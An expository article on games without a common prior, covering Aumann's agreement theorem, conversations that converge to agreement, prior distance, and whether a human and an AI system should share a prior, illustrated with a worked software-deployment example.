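# Games Without a Common Prior and Disagreement Between Humans and AI

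## Beliefs, information and priors in a game

Game theory studies decisions whose outcome depends on the choices of several people. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each combination of actions is for each player. Often the players lack some fact that matters. For example, a firm may not know its rival's costs, or an employer may not know how able an applicant is. Economists call these games of incomplete information, and they use probabilities to describe what each player believes about the missing facts.

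Most of this work assumes that players who had the same information would hold the same probabilities, which is called the common prior assumption. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, found the assumption in the vast majority of the literature on differing information and asked why economists let people have personal tastes but not personal probabilities. According to Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, research on whether games with incomplete information have equilibria still mostly adopts it. Without the assumption, two players can see the same evidence, reason from it correctly, and still disagree about what is likely. That possibility changes how people bet, bargain, take advice and delegate. It also matters for dealings between a person and an AI system, who may not start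 from the same probabilities.

### States, partitions and posteriors

A *state* is a full description of everything relevant that is uncertain, and exactly one state is true. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Games with Incomplete Information* gives the example of a firm deciding whether to hire a worker of unknown ability. This example needs only two states, one in which the worker has high ability and one in which the worker has low ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes three diners, Cathy, Jennifer and Mark, each of whom may or may not have barbecue sauce on their face, which makes eight states. An *event* is a set of states. For example, "exactly one diner is messy" is an event with three states in it.

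A player's *prior* is the set of probabilities the player assigns to the states before receiving any private information. The firm's prior might put 3/4 on high ability. If the firm gains 1 from hiring a high-ability worker and loses 1 from hiring a low-ability one, its expected gain from hiring is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, so it hires.

An *information partition* represents a player's private information. It divides the states into separate cells, and the player can tell which cell contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states inside it. Cathy sees the other two faces but not her own, so her partition has four cells of two states each, and the two states in a cell differ only in whether she is messy. A player *knows* an event when every state in the player's current cell belongs to that event, so Cathy knows whether Mark is messy but not whether she is.

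On learning the cell, the player drops the states outside it and scales up the probabilities of those inside until they again add up to one. The result is the *posterior*. In symbols, for an event E and a cell C,

P(E given C) = P(E and C) / P(C).

*Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) illustrates how priors and information determine beliefs with an example that has five states. Player 1 can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}, and player 2 can tell only whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5}. Both start by assigning probability 1/5 to each state. If the true state is 1, player 1 ends up assigning 1/3 to each of the first three states, and player 2 assigns 1/2 to each of the first two. Their probabilities for state 1 differ only because they have learned different things.

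For a question with only two answers, Bayes' rule has a handier form. The *odds* of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 3/4 becomes 3 to 1. The rule then reads

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose that 60% of able workers can produce a glowing reference and 20% of the others can. The ratio is 3, and a firm that sees such a reference moves from odds of 3 to 1 to odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. What the firm believed beforehand and what the reference is worth stand here as separate factors. Two firms with different priors can agree entirely about the second factor.

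### Common knowledge

A fact is *mutual knowledge* when everyone knows it, and *common knowledge* when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The encyclopedia's example is a class in which each student has heard privately that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, but each student may think that nobody else knows. Once a student says it aloud in front of the others, it becomes common knowledge.

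In state 1 of the five-state case, both players know that the true state is 1, 2 or 3, but this is not common knowledge. Player 1 cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 player 2 would be unable to rule out states 4 and 5. Player 1 therefore does not know that player 2 knows the true state is 1, 2 or 3.

Robert Aumann's 1976 analysis gives a mechanical test for common knowledge. The test starts with the true state and adds every state that some player cannot distinguish from it, then repeats this for each added state until no new states appear. An event is common knowledge if it contains the resulting set. If the true state in this example is state 1, player 1's partition adds states 2 and 3, and player 2's then adds 4 and 5, so the players have common knowledge only that one of the five states is true.

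A public announcement can matter even when it tells nobody a new fact. Suppose two of the diners have sauce on their faces, so every diner can already see at least one messy face. The cook tells everyone together that at least one person is messy, and that he will ring a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons that the other would have wiped her face at that ring if she had seen no other messy face. Each therefore realizes that her own face is messy, and both wipe their faces at the second ring.

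### Harsanyi's types

In a game, what a player should do depends on the other players' beliefs as well as on the facts, and this delayed the theory for a long time. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, explained the difficulty with two firms that compete on price, neither of which knows the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's beliefs, and so on. Writing all this down would require an infinite hierarchy of probability distributions over probability distributions.

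Harsanyi represented everything private about a player with a single variable, the player's *type*. A firm's type, for example, specifies its costs, its financial resources, and how much it knows about its rival. He then imagined a lottery before play that draws a type for every player. All the players know the lottery's joint probability distribution, but each sees only their own type.

The lottery determines every level of the infinite hierarchy of beliefs. Suppose each firm has either high or low costs, and the lottery gives probability 1/3 each to the pairs high–high, high–low and low–low (the first firm's costs come first), and none to low–high. The MIT notes use a distribution of this shape as an exercise in Bayes' rule. If the first firm has high costs, it assigns probability 1/2 to each type of rival. It can also work out that a high-cost rival would be certain of facing a high-cost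 firm, while a low-cost rival would think the two possibilities equally likely. The third level follows from the second in the same way. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, describes types as a simple and parsimonious way to represent such hierarchies, and in this example three numbers replace an infinite list of beliefs.

The lottery's distribution is a common prior. Harsanyi used it to turn a game whose rules the players do not fully know into something closer to a card game, in which everyone knows the deck but sees only their own hand. This works if each type's beliefs equal the lottery's probabilities conditional on the player being that type. Harsanyi called such beliefs consistent.

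Taken literally, the story requires a moment at which a firm exists but does not yet know its own costs, an assumption Harsanyi himself called unrealistic. *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2023) treats the draw as a metaphor. On this reading, one can analyse the players' behaviour as if they had once been symmetrically ignorant without supposing that they ever were, so the prior need not be a belief that anyone held.

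Comparing two priors directly can therefore mislead. Hellman and Pintér return to the five states and give player 1 a new prior, with 1/6 on each of the first three states and 1/4 on each of the last two, while player 2 keeps 1/5 throughout. The priors now differ, but player 1's posteriors are unchanged because the proportions within each cell are the same, so the players will bet and trade exactly as if they had a common prior. Behaviour depends on whether some single prior could have produced everyone's posteriors, and a game has different priors in the relevant sense when no single prior could have done so.

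### What separate priors give up

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) notes that in any finite model one can find, for each player, a prior that yields that player's beliefs by conditioning. The substantive assumption is that a single prior works for all players. This assumption fails when two players with identical information hold different probabilities, but it can also fail in less obvious ways. In an example from Kojevnikov and Song, each player's type is a number, and each player expects the other's number to be near their own, with errors that follow a bell curve. If the two players disagree about the curve's width, no single prior could produce both sets of beliefs.

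Dropping the common prior removes the neutral point of view along with the lottery. Harsanyi pictured an outside observer who has exactly the information that the players share, and whose probabilities describe the process that created the situation. When priors differ, no such observer exists, and each player judges how well a plan can be expected to turn out from their own prior. The players also lose a way of learning from each other. Under a common prior, two players whose probabilities differ must have different information. Without one, they may disagree only because their priors differ.

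Much of the standard analysis of games still works without a common prior. Each player still updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the best action given their own beliefs, and if the priors are common knowledge, each can predict what the others will conclude from any given evidence. The standard solution, the *Bayesian equilibrium*, also still applies. In this equilibrium, every type of every player does what is best given that type's beliefs and the other players' strategies, and the beliefs need not come from a common prior. Kojevnikov and Song prove that an equilibrium exists in a wide class of games without a common prior, under a condition on beliefs that always holds when each player has finitely many types. An equilibrium can fail to exist when the sets of types are very rich.

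Harsanyi recognized early on that the theory did not require consistency, and he credited Reinhard Selten with a version of the model that does without it by treating every possible type as a separate player who picks a strategy in advance. Still, Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, advised analysts to use a consistent model unless they had special reasons not to. Whether an encounter between a human and an AI system gives them such reasons is disputed.

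### The deployment example

The following case is an illustration made for this text, with invented numbers. A human and an AI system must decide whether to deploy a software update. The update is either safe or harmful. Deploying it pays 1 if it is safe and −2 if it is harmful, and holding it back pays 0. Both parties want the same payoffs, so no conflict of interest comes into it. If p is the probability that the update is safe, deploying has an expected payoff of

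p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2,

which is positive when p exceeds 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1. Each party would deploy above that line and hold back below it.

The human's prior probability that the update is safe is 0.5, and the AI's is 0.9. Before they decide, they run a test, which passes with probability 0.8 if the update is safe and 0.2 if it is harmful. Both see the result, and all the numbers given so far are common knowledge between them.

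A full state therefore specifies whether the update is safe and whether it passes, which makes four states. The human's prior assigns 0.4 to safe-and-pass, 0.1 to safe-and-fail, 0.1 to harmful-and-pass and 0.4 to harmful-and-fail. The AI's prior assigns 0.72, 0.18, 0.02 and 0.08, in the same order. They therefore disagree about the test result as well, since the human expects a pass with probability 0.5 and the AI with probability 0.74. Both have the same partition, with one cell for a pass and one for a fail.

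The posteriors are quick to calculate in odds form. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so it raises the human's odds from 1:1 to 4:1 and the AI's from 9:1 to 36:1. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, so it lowers the human's odds to 1:4 and the AI's to 9:4.

| | Human: probability of safe | Human: expected payoff from deploying | AI: probability of safe | AI: expected payoff from deploying |
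|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| After a pass | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.973 | 0.92 |
| After a fail | 0.20 | −1.40 | 0.692 | 0.08 |

If the update passes the test, the human and the AI still assign different probabilities, but both are above 2/3, so they deploy it. If it fails, they disagree about what to do. The human expects a heavy loss from deploying and would now hold back, while the AI, at 0.692, is still just above the threshold and would deploy. Both have revised their beliefs correctly on the same evidence, and they agree on how reliable the test is. With either result, the AI's odds remain nine times the human's, as they were before the test.

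After either result, the two parties also *agree to disagree*, in the technical sense that they hold different posteriors for the same event and these posteriors are common knowledge. Aumann proved in 1976 that players with a common prior cannot agree to disagree.

So far the AI has seen nothing that the human has not. Suppose instead that it also examined the update's code before the test, and that its 0.9 reflects what it found. If the AI started at 0.5, like the human, its findings must be nine times as likely for a safe update as for a harmful one, and the human has good reason to move to 0.9 as well. If the 0.9 comes entirely from the AI's prior, a human who stands by their own prior learns nothing about the update from hearing it. The human hears the same number in both cases, and in practice it may reflect both the AI's prior and its findings.

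## Why people with the same prior cannot agree to disagree

If two people have the same prior, their probabilities for an event can differ only because they have different evidence, so each has a reason to revise on hearing the other's probability. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even when they have quite different information and neither knows what the other has seen.

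### The proof on one roll of a die

Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of sight of Alice and Bob, who both assign probability 1/6 to each number. Alice learns only whether the roll is at most 2, and Bob learns only whether it is at most 4. Alice's partition has the cells {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, and Bob's has the cells {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. The event in question is that the roll is odd.

1. *Find the commonly known set.* Whatever the roll, Aumann's test for common knowledge leads to all six numbers. If Alice's posterior is common knowledge, it must therefore have the same value, a, in both of her cells. Otherwise somebody, at some level of "Bob knows that Alice knows", could not rule out the cell where it differs.
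2. *Rearrange Bayes' rule in each of Alice's cells.* The probability of "odd and in this cell" equals a times the probability of the cell. This gives 1/6 = a × 2/6 for {1, 2}, and 2/6 = a × 4/6 for {3, 4, 5, 6}.
3. *Add the equations.* The total is 3/6 = a × 1.
4. *Do the same for Bob.* With b for his posterior, his cells give 2/6 = b × 4/6 and 1/6 = b × 2/6, which add up to 3/6 = b × 1.
5. *Compare the totals.* **This is the line that uses the common prior.** The 3/6 in Alice's total and the 3/6 in Bob's are the same number because both come from the same prior. Hence a = b.

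The argument works for any finite partitions. Each person's posterior equals the prior probability of the event given the commonly known set, so people with the same prior must have the same posterior.

In the deployment example, the first four steps still work after the public failed test, but the fifth does not. The commonly known set now contains two states, safe-and-fail and harmful-and-fail. The human's equation is 0.1 = h × 0.5, so h is 0.2. The AI's is 0.18 = a × 0.26, so a is 0.692. The left-hand sides come from different priors, so the two results need not be equal. Further conversation would not help, because both parties have seen the same evidence.

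### Announcing probabilities in turn

The theorem assumes that two people's posteriors are already common knowledge, which requires more than each person knowing the other's posterior. Aumann illustrated the difference with four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and the event {1, 4}. Alice learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob learns only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. If the true state is 1, Alice's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Bob cannot rule out state 3, where Alice would not know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1. Bob therefore does not know that Alice knows his posterior, so the posteriors are not common knowledge and can differ.

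Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that such a disagreement disappears if the two people take turns announcing their posteriors and revise them after each announcement. In the four-state case, the conversation goes as follows.

| Turn | Announcement | What the listener can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice: 1/2 | Nothing, since she would say 1/2 in every state |
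| 2 | Bob: 1/3 | State 4, where he would have said 1 |
| 3 | Alice: 1/2 | State 3, where she would now have said 0 |
| 4 | Bob: 1/2 | Nothing more |

Alice announces the same number twice, but only her second announcement is informative, because by then she has heard Bob's. The messy diners learned from the public ring of the bell in the same way.

The process must end because there are only finitely many states to rule out. Once both people have made an announcement that rules out nothing, their posteriors are common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

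When two people exchange probabilities, each infers what the other must have seen to arrive at that number, rather than splitting the difference as in haggling. Aumann gave the example of a coin of unknown bias. Both people start out treating every bias as equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. If Alice sees heads and Bob sees tails, their probabilities of heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3, and after exchanging them both move to 1/2. If both see heads, they already agree on 2/3, but after the exchange both should move to 3/4, because each has learned of a second head.

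The inference is harder when different evidence could have produced the same number. Suppose Alice sees three heads and a tail, Bob sees one head and three tails, and neither knows how many tosses the other saw. Their posteriors are again 2/3 and 1/3. Alice cannot tell whether Bob's 1/3 reflects one toss or four, so she may reasonably give more weight to her own evidence. Their posteriors may still differ after the first exchange, but they will eventually become equal if the exchanges continue.

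Some of these conversations look strange from outside. For any n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could construct a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and then suddenly agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they proved that any finite list of probabilities, announced by two people in turn, could be the start of a conversation between perfect Bayesians with a common prior, provided that when one of them announces 0 or 1 the other agrees at once.

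Their construction works backwards from the final opinions. It starts with a situation in which both people would say 3/4, with a weight of 3/4 on states where the event is true and 1/4 on states where it is false. Adding a state of weight 2, in which the event is false and which only Bob could recognize, makes Alice open with 0.75/3 = 1/4 instead. When Bob answers 3/4 rather than 0, she learns that the added state is not the true one and moves to 3/4. Repeating this step adds any number of earlier opinions. The same method can produce a conversation in which an expert never changes position while the other person's opinion keeps changing.

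A transcript alone therefore cannot show that two parties have different priors. If an observer sees a human repeat 0.2 and an AI repeat 0.692, the two could still be early in a conversation that will end in agreement. In the deployment example, both saw the same test and had no private information, so their different probabilities must come from different priors.

### How long agreement takes

If agreement required people to exchange everything they knew, the theorem would have little practical meaning. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began from the conjecture that this was why honest people disagree, and proved that it is not. Let two people with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an event. After at most

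1/(δε²)

messages, their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. To come within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4, they need at most 64 messages. To come within 0.1 with probability 0.9, they need at most 1,000. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so the bound is the same whether the parties know ten facts or ten billion.

The reason is that each message sent during a substantial disagreement uses up part of a fixed allowance. Suppose Alice has just announced her estimate A, and Bob has updated his own estimate to B. Bob now has everything that her number conveys as well as his own information. It follows that

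average of B² − average of A² = average of (B − A)²,

where the averages run over all states, weighted by the common prior. If the estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the right-hand side is more than δε². When Bob replies, the average square of Alice's new estimate exceeds his by at least as much again, and so on with every message. But an estimate between 0 and 1 has an average square of at most 1. The increases must therefore stop within 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are.

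The messages can also be short. Aaronson imagined a third person who has the same prior and hears the conversation but knows nothing else. Alice and Bob need only say whether their own estimate is well above, well below or close to that person's, which takes two bits. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), though with a much larger constant. Computation is a more serious obstacle. Aaronson found a way for parties with limited computing power to imitate the process convincingly. The computation needed does not depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which makes the method impractical.

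The theorem guarantees agreement with probability 1 − δ under the shared prior, so it establishes only that both people expect to agree when they start the conversation. If the prior is badly wrong about the world, the true state could be one where they still disagree, even though the prior gives such states little probability.

Real arguments seldom begin with that expectation. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%. If they share a prior, she should expect him, on average, to move all the way to 90%, though he might end up at 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows. In the deployment example, by contrast, the AI knows after the failed test that the human will stay at 0.2, no matter how often it announces its own 0.692.

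### When knowledge is only nearly common

Exact common knowledge is hard to achieve, because it has infinitely many levels and a message may get lost or the listener may mishear it. Several results show that the theorem can still apply to real conversations, because its conclusion weakens only gradually as common knowledge becomes less exact.

The older approach replaces knowledge with high probability. An event is *common p-belief* if everyone assigns it a probability of at least p, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. If two people have a common prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, those posteriors cannot differ by more than 1 − p. According to *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025), this bound comes from a result that Monderer and Samet proved and Neeman later sharpened. With p = 0.95 the largest possible gap is 0.05, and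 with p = 1 the result becomes Aumann's theorem.

Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, measured the shortfall with two numbers, which have nothing to do with Aaronson's δ and ε. Take some set of circumstances B, for example that both messages arrived intact. The first number, δ, limits how badly either person can misidentify B, as a share of B's probability. The second, ε, limits the share of B in which the posteriors are not what people take them to be. If 3δ + 2ε is at most 1, the posteriors differ by at most

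(2δ + ε)/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, this is just under 0.05. Unlike the earlier results, theirs also cover continuous quantities, which have too many states to list.

They also analysed a conversation over a noisy channel, in which each announced estimate arrives with a random error. If the variance of the error never exceeds v, the average squared gap between the final estimates is at most 2√(v × V), where V is the prior variance of the quantity being estimated. This bound is fairly loose. For an event with a prior probability of 1/2, V is 1/4, and an error with a standard deviation of one percentage point still allows a typical gap of ten points.

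### Honest reports and correct updating

Announcing a posterior makes it common knowledge only if, as Aumann put it, the two people trust each other. If Bob suspects that Alice is exaggerating, the number she announces becomes common knowledge but her actual posterior does not, and the theorem does not apply to the announced number. A known distortion does much less harm, because if both know that Alice always adds 0.1, Bob can subtract it.

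The theorem also assumes that both people update correctly and that this is common knowledge. Aumann observed that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily" about probabilities. This might be evidence that their priors differ, but he did not think it conclusive, because each may suspect the other of ignoring unwelcome information or of making systematic errors like those the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented.

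How much disagreement this allows depends on how much the common prior covers. Aaronson pointed out that a prior over everything would include probabilities for each way of weighing the evidence or reading an ambiguous sentence. Two people with such a prior would agree on how likely Bob is to overrate a certain kind of evidence, and both would correct for it. On this view, many everyday explanations of disagreement are really differences in priors. The rest are failures to update, for example when Bob has a bias and does not correct for it.

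Bayes' rule also sometimes gives no answer, because it divides by the prior probability of what a person has learned, and that probability can be zero. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, used this gap to construct a disagreement. Alice and Bob both start out certain that the state is d, when in fact it is b. Alice learns that it is b or c and becomes certain of b. Bob learns that it is a, b or c and becomes certain of c. Alice now gives b a probability of 1 and Bob gives it 0. Each is certain of the other's opinion, certain that the other is certain of theirs, and so on. They can disagree despite having the same prior because it doesn't determine what they should believe after learning something they had given zero probability.

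Yang and Brandenburger restored the agreement result under conditions that are in some ways weaker than a common prior. People must be certain of their own opinions and treat whatever they are certain of as part of their information. Two people must also have the same probabilities given the narrowest commonly available piece of information, though they may differ elsewhere. The human and the AI in the deployment example do not meet this last condition, because both have seen only the failed test and they have different probabilities given that result.

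### Prior distance

Hellman showed in *Almost Common Priors* that players without a common prior can agree to disagree only up to a limit, which depends on how far their beliefs are from having a common prior. Economists have often defended the common prior assumption by arguing that a model without it could produce almost any outcome. Hellman's result shows that this is too pessimistic about agreeing to disagree.

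To measure this, collect every prior that would produce the first player's posteriors, and do the same for the second player. There are usually many, because the posteriors fix only the proportions inside each cell. Then find the closest pair, with one prior from each collection. The *prior distance* is

d = ½ × the smallest possible value of Σ |p₁(s) − p₂(s)|,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two priors and the sum runs over all states s in the commonly known set. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 exactly when some single prior fits both players. It is 0, for instance, in the five-state example of Hellman and Pintér, even with the two different priors.

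Hellman proved that if two players' posteriors for an event are common knowledge, they differ by at most d. One argument for this reuses the first four steps of Aumann's proof to show that every prior that fits a player gives the event that player's posterior. Two priors at distance d cannot differ by more than d on the probability of any event, so the posteriors cannot either. Similarly, if it is common knowledge that both sides of a bet expect to gain at least some amount, that amount is at most d times the largest stake.

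In the deployment example, the prior distance is 0.4 before the test, the gap between 0.5 and 0.9. It is 0.17 after a public pass and 0.49 after a public fail. A limit of 0.49 barely restricts how far the posteriors can differ, but the result is useful when the prior distance is small. If the human and the AI had a prior distance of 0.05, and their posteriors were common knowledge, they could disagree about whether to deploy only when both posteriors were within 0.05 of the 2/3 threshold. Each would then expect to lose at most 0.15 by giving way to the other.

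Hellman also showed that the distance shrinks or stays the same as players receive more information. If only the AI saw the test result, for example, the distance would fall from 0.4 to about 0.31. The AI would then have two possible posteriors, and any weighted average of them would be a prior that fits its beliefs, so there would be more priors from which to choose the closest pair. This reasoning requires that the players' uncertainty still links all the states. But a public result separates them, and the distance within one part can be larger than it was for the whole, as it is after the failed test.

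Even players with very different priors may be unable to disagree about particular questions. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, explained this geometrically. If the players' priors are written as lists of numbers, whether they can disagree depends on how the question lines up with the difference between the lists, and on some questions the differences cancel out. For instance, before the test, the human and the AI both assign a probability of 0.8 to the test giving the right answer, which is 0.4 + 0.4 for the human and 0.72 + 0.08 for the AI.

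Small distances matter because an exact common prior is a special case. Hellman cites work with Dov Samet showing that, in a precise mathematical sense, almost all combinations of posteriors have no common prior. A theorem that held only at a distance of exactly 0 would rarely apply.

### Agreement without shared information

Two people can agree on a probability while sharing almost none of what they know. Suppose that an update is safe only if its file format matches the server's. The AI knows the update's format and the human knows the server's. Under their common prior, each format is independently equally likely to be old or new. Whatever format each of them sees, both assign a probability of 1/2 to "safe", so they agree from the start and announcing their probabilities reveals nothing. At 1/2 they hold the update back and get 0. If each had named the format they knew, they would have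 known whether the update was safe and deployed it half the time, for an average payoff of 0.5.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that the agreement people reach by announcing posteriors can differ in this way from the one they would reach by exchanging the information itself. They also found that a prior chosen at random will almost never produce such a case. For example, if the server's format is new with probability 0.51, the AI reports 0.51 when the update's format is new and 0.49 when it is old. The human can infer the format from the number and at once knows the answer.

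However, that result relies on exact numbers and exact inference. If the AI rounds its report to the nearest 0.1, it says 0.5 in both cases and the human learns nothing. A person who hears 0.51 would also have to know which observation leads to 0.51 and which to 0.49. With richer evidence, few people could work backwards from a probability to what the speaker had seen, so the parties would do better to exchange the evidence directly.

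Agreement does not imply accuracy. Aaronson noted that two people who ignore all their evidence and both answer 1/2 agree before either has sent a message. The bound on the conversation's length concerns only how close the two estimates are to each other, so people who share a mistaken prior can converge just as quickly on a wrong answer.

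## Whether a human and an AI should share a prior

In the deployment example, the same failed test leaves the human at 0.2 and the AI at 0.692 because they started at 0.5 and 0.9. If rationality required a common prior, at least one of them would have been irrational before seeing any evidence. Economists and philosophers have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly with people in mind. Evolution and upbringing shape a person's prior, while architecture and training data shape an AI's, and some of the arguments depend on these origins. All of the arguments rely on the assumption that each party has coherent probabilities, and whether a language model does is an empirical question.

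### Harsanyi's and Aumann's case

Harsanyi held that differences in probabilities should come only from differences in information. Aumann called this the Harsanyi doctrine. The reasoning has three steps.

1. Only information can justify a probability. Temperament and luck cannot.
2. Two rational people with the same information therefore have the same probabilities.
3. Imagine removing everything that either of them has ever learned. They now have the same information, namely none, so their probabilities are the same. Those probabilities are the common prior.

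The argument depends almost entirely on its first step. The human and the AI in the deployment example both obey the rules of probability and update by Bayes' rule, so the doctrine needs a further standard that at least one of them violates. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, reports that Harsanyi proposed several, such as preferring simple hypotheses and treating cases as equally likely when nothing distinguishes them. These rules work well for a lottery ticket, but for a software update the second rule's answer depends on how the cases are divided. It gives "safe" a probability of 1/2 if the cases are safe and harmful, but 1/3 if they are safe, slightly harmful and very harmful.

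Hédoin adds that when an event depends on what people do, Ann's correct prior for it depends on Bob's choices, and therefore on Bob's prior. A rule for picking priors is right for Ann only if she believes that Bob follows it too, and no rule can guarantee that.

Aumann's theorem requires more than the three steps establish. The steps imply that rational people start from the same prior, but not that each knows the other is rational or knows what the prior is, let alone that these things are common knowledge.

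The Delphi technique combines expert opinion by having each expert give an estimate and then revise it after seeing the others'. Aumann thought that reconciling probabilities this way makes sense if the experts are indirectly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ innately.

Applying the doctrine to an AI requires deciding what counts as information and what counts as part of the prior. If the training data count as information, so does a person's upbringing. That leaves the AI's architecture, training procedure and random initial weights, and the person's genome. Even these reflect some contact with the world, since natural selection kept brains that coped with it and engineers kept architectures that predicted well, so someone could count them as information too. If every difference were reclassified this way, the doctrine would be very hard to refute, because no human and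 AI have ever had the same information, but it would also be of little use to a human who cannot read the training data.

### Probabilities as personal as tastes

The standard theory of rational choice, due to Leonard Savage, derives a person's utilities, which measure how much they value each outcome, and their probabilities from their choices. It derives both separately for each person, and Morris relied on this when he asked why economists treat only the utilities as personal.

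According to Hédoin, Morris found that most defences of the common prior were practical. One was that a modeller who is free to choose any priors can explain anything. Hellman's limit on disagreement partly addresses this worry. Economists let modellers choose any tastes, even though that also allows them to explain a great deal.

Halpern and Kets (2014), in *Ambiguous Language and Common Priors*, quote Morris as willing to appeal to unexplained differences in priors only when "we can imagine an origin for the differences in beliefs." A human and an AI meet this condition more easily than two economists do, because their priors came from such different processes.

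Priors are unlike tastes, however, in that facts can count against them. Nobody is mistaken in preferring tea to coffee, but if an AI assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of a thousand updates being safe and only six hundred are, something is wrong with its probabilities, however personal they are. A human therefore has a reason to care how an AI got its prior.

A common prior could also come from a less demanding source, shared culture. Hédoin cites Herbert Gintis, who regarded common priors as a product of common culture rather than of rationality. A language model trained on human writing absorbs part of that culture, so on this view it may share much of its prior with its users. This overlap would come from the training data, so it could fail on questions that people seldom write about.

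### Whether the prior stage has to exist

Step 3 of Harsanyi's and Aumann's case assumes a moment before anyone had learned anything. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) objected that this moment can be understood in two ways, neither of which helps Aumann. If it occurred, the players' priors were actual beliefs, and nothing guarantees that these were equal or that everyone knew them. If it never occurred, the model only describes what players believe now, about the facts and about each other. The priors are then a by-product of the notation, and it is unclear what it would mean for them to be equal.

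According to Hédoin, Aumann replied with a short theorem. He assumed that people with the same information always have the same probabilities, and that everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Two people who know nothing therefore have equal probabilities. If one of them learns something, and then the other does, each person's new probabilities come from that shared starting point by Bayes' rule, so the two have a common prior. Aumann accepted that the starting point might be imaginary, because arguments from axioms often rely on "hypothetical, artificial situations that never existed."

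Hédoin considers the reply circular because its first assumption, that only information can make people differ, is what critics of the common prior deny. Aumann also wrote that there was no evidence, or even argument, that people could hold different priors and all know it. Hédoin finds this surprising because it is easy to find people who have the same information and still disagree, for example when betting on sport.

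*How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) gives a better answer to Gul's complaint that the assumption has no meaning without a prior stage. It restates the assumption in terms of present beliefs. Roughly, players have a common prior when they have no disagreement that is common knowledge among them. After the public failed test, the human and the AI do have such a disagreement, so they lack a common prior, whatever happened in the past. The restatement makes the assumption meaningful, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to satisfy it.

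An AI comes closer than a person to having a real prior stage. The untrained network is one candidate, but its outputs are close to noise, and few people would call them beliefs about software. A trained model that hasn't yet seen the code is a more useful candidate. An engineer can ask it about a software update, then ask a fresh copy that has seen the code. The first answer can't affect the second, as it would if a person were asked twice.

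### Hanson's argument from origins

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) argued for common priors without assuming that people with the same information must agree. His premise concerns only the consistency of one person's beliefs. If you were convinced that fleas sing, and then learned that experimenters had given you this conviction by altering your brain, it would seem irrational to keep it. People's beliefs about where their priors came from can therefore count against those priors.

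Ordinary models cannot express such beliefs, because each player's prior is the same in every state and is always common knowledge. Hanson therefore imagined an earlier point of view from which it is still uncertain who will receive which prior. A player's *pre-prior* gives probabilities to the facts and to the possible assignments of priors, taken together. The *pre-rationality* condition links the two levels:

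qᵢ(E given that the players receive priors p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E),

where qᵢ is player i's pre-prior and E is any ordinary event. In words, your prior should equal what you would have believed, from the earlier point of view, on learning who received which prior. Different players may have different pre-priors.

The condition implies that, from the earlier point of view, your own prior is informative about E, because you would have received a different prior for E only if E had a different probability. It also implies that once you know your own prior, the other players' priors give you no further information about E.

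The deployment example shows how demanding this condition is. Compare the actual assignment, in which the human starts at 0.5 and the AI at 0.9, with the reverse, and suppose that each party's pre-prior makes the two assignments equally likely. To satisfy the condition, the human's pre-prior must give "safe" a probability of 0.5 under the actual assignment and 0.9 under the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the human must then believe that the process would have given the human the higher number with probability 0.64 if the update is safe, but only 0.17 if it is harmful. The AI must believe that these probabilities are 0.36 and 0.83. Each must therefore believe that the process tended to give it the more accurate of the two numbers.

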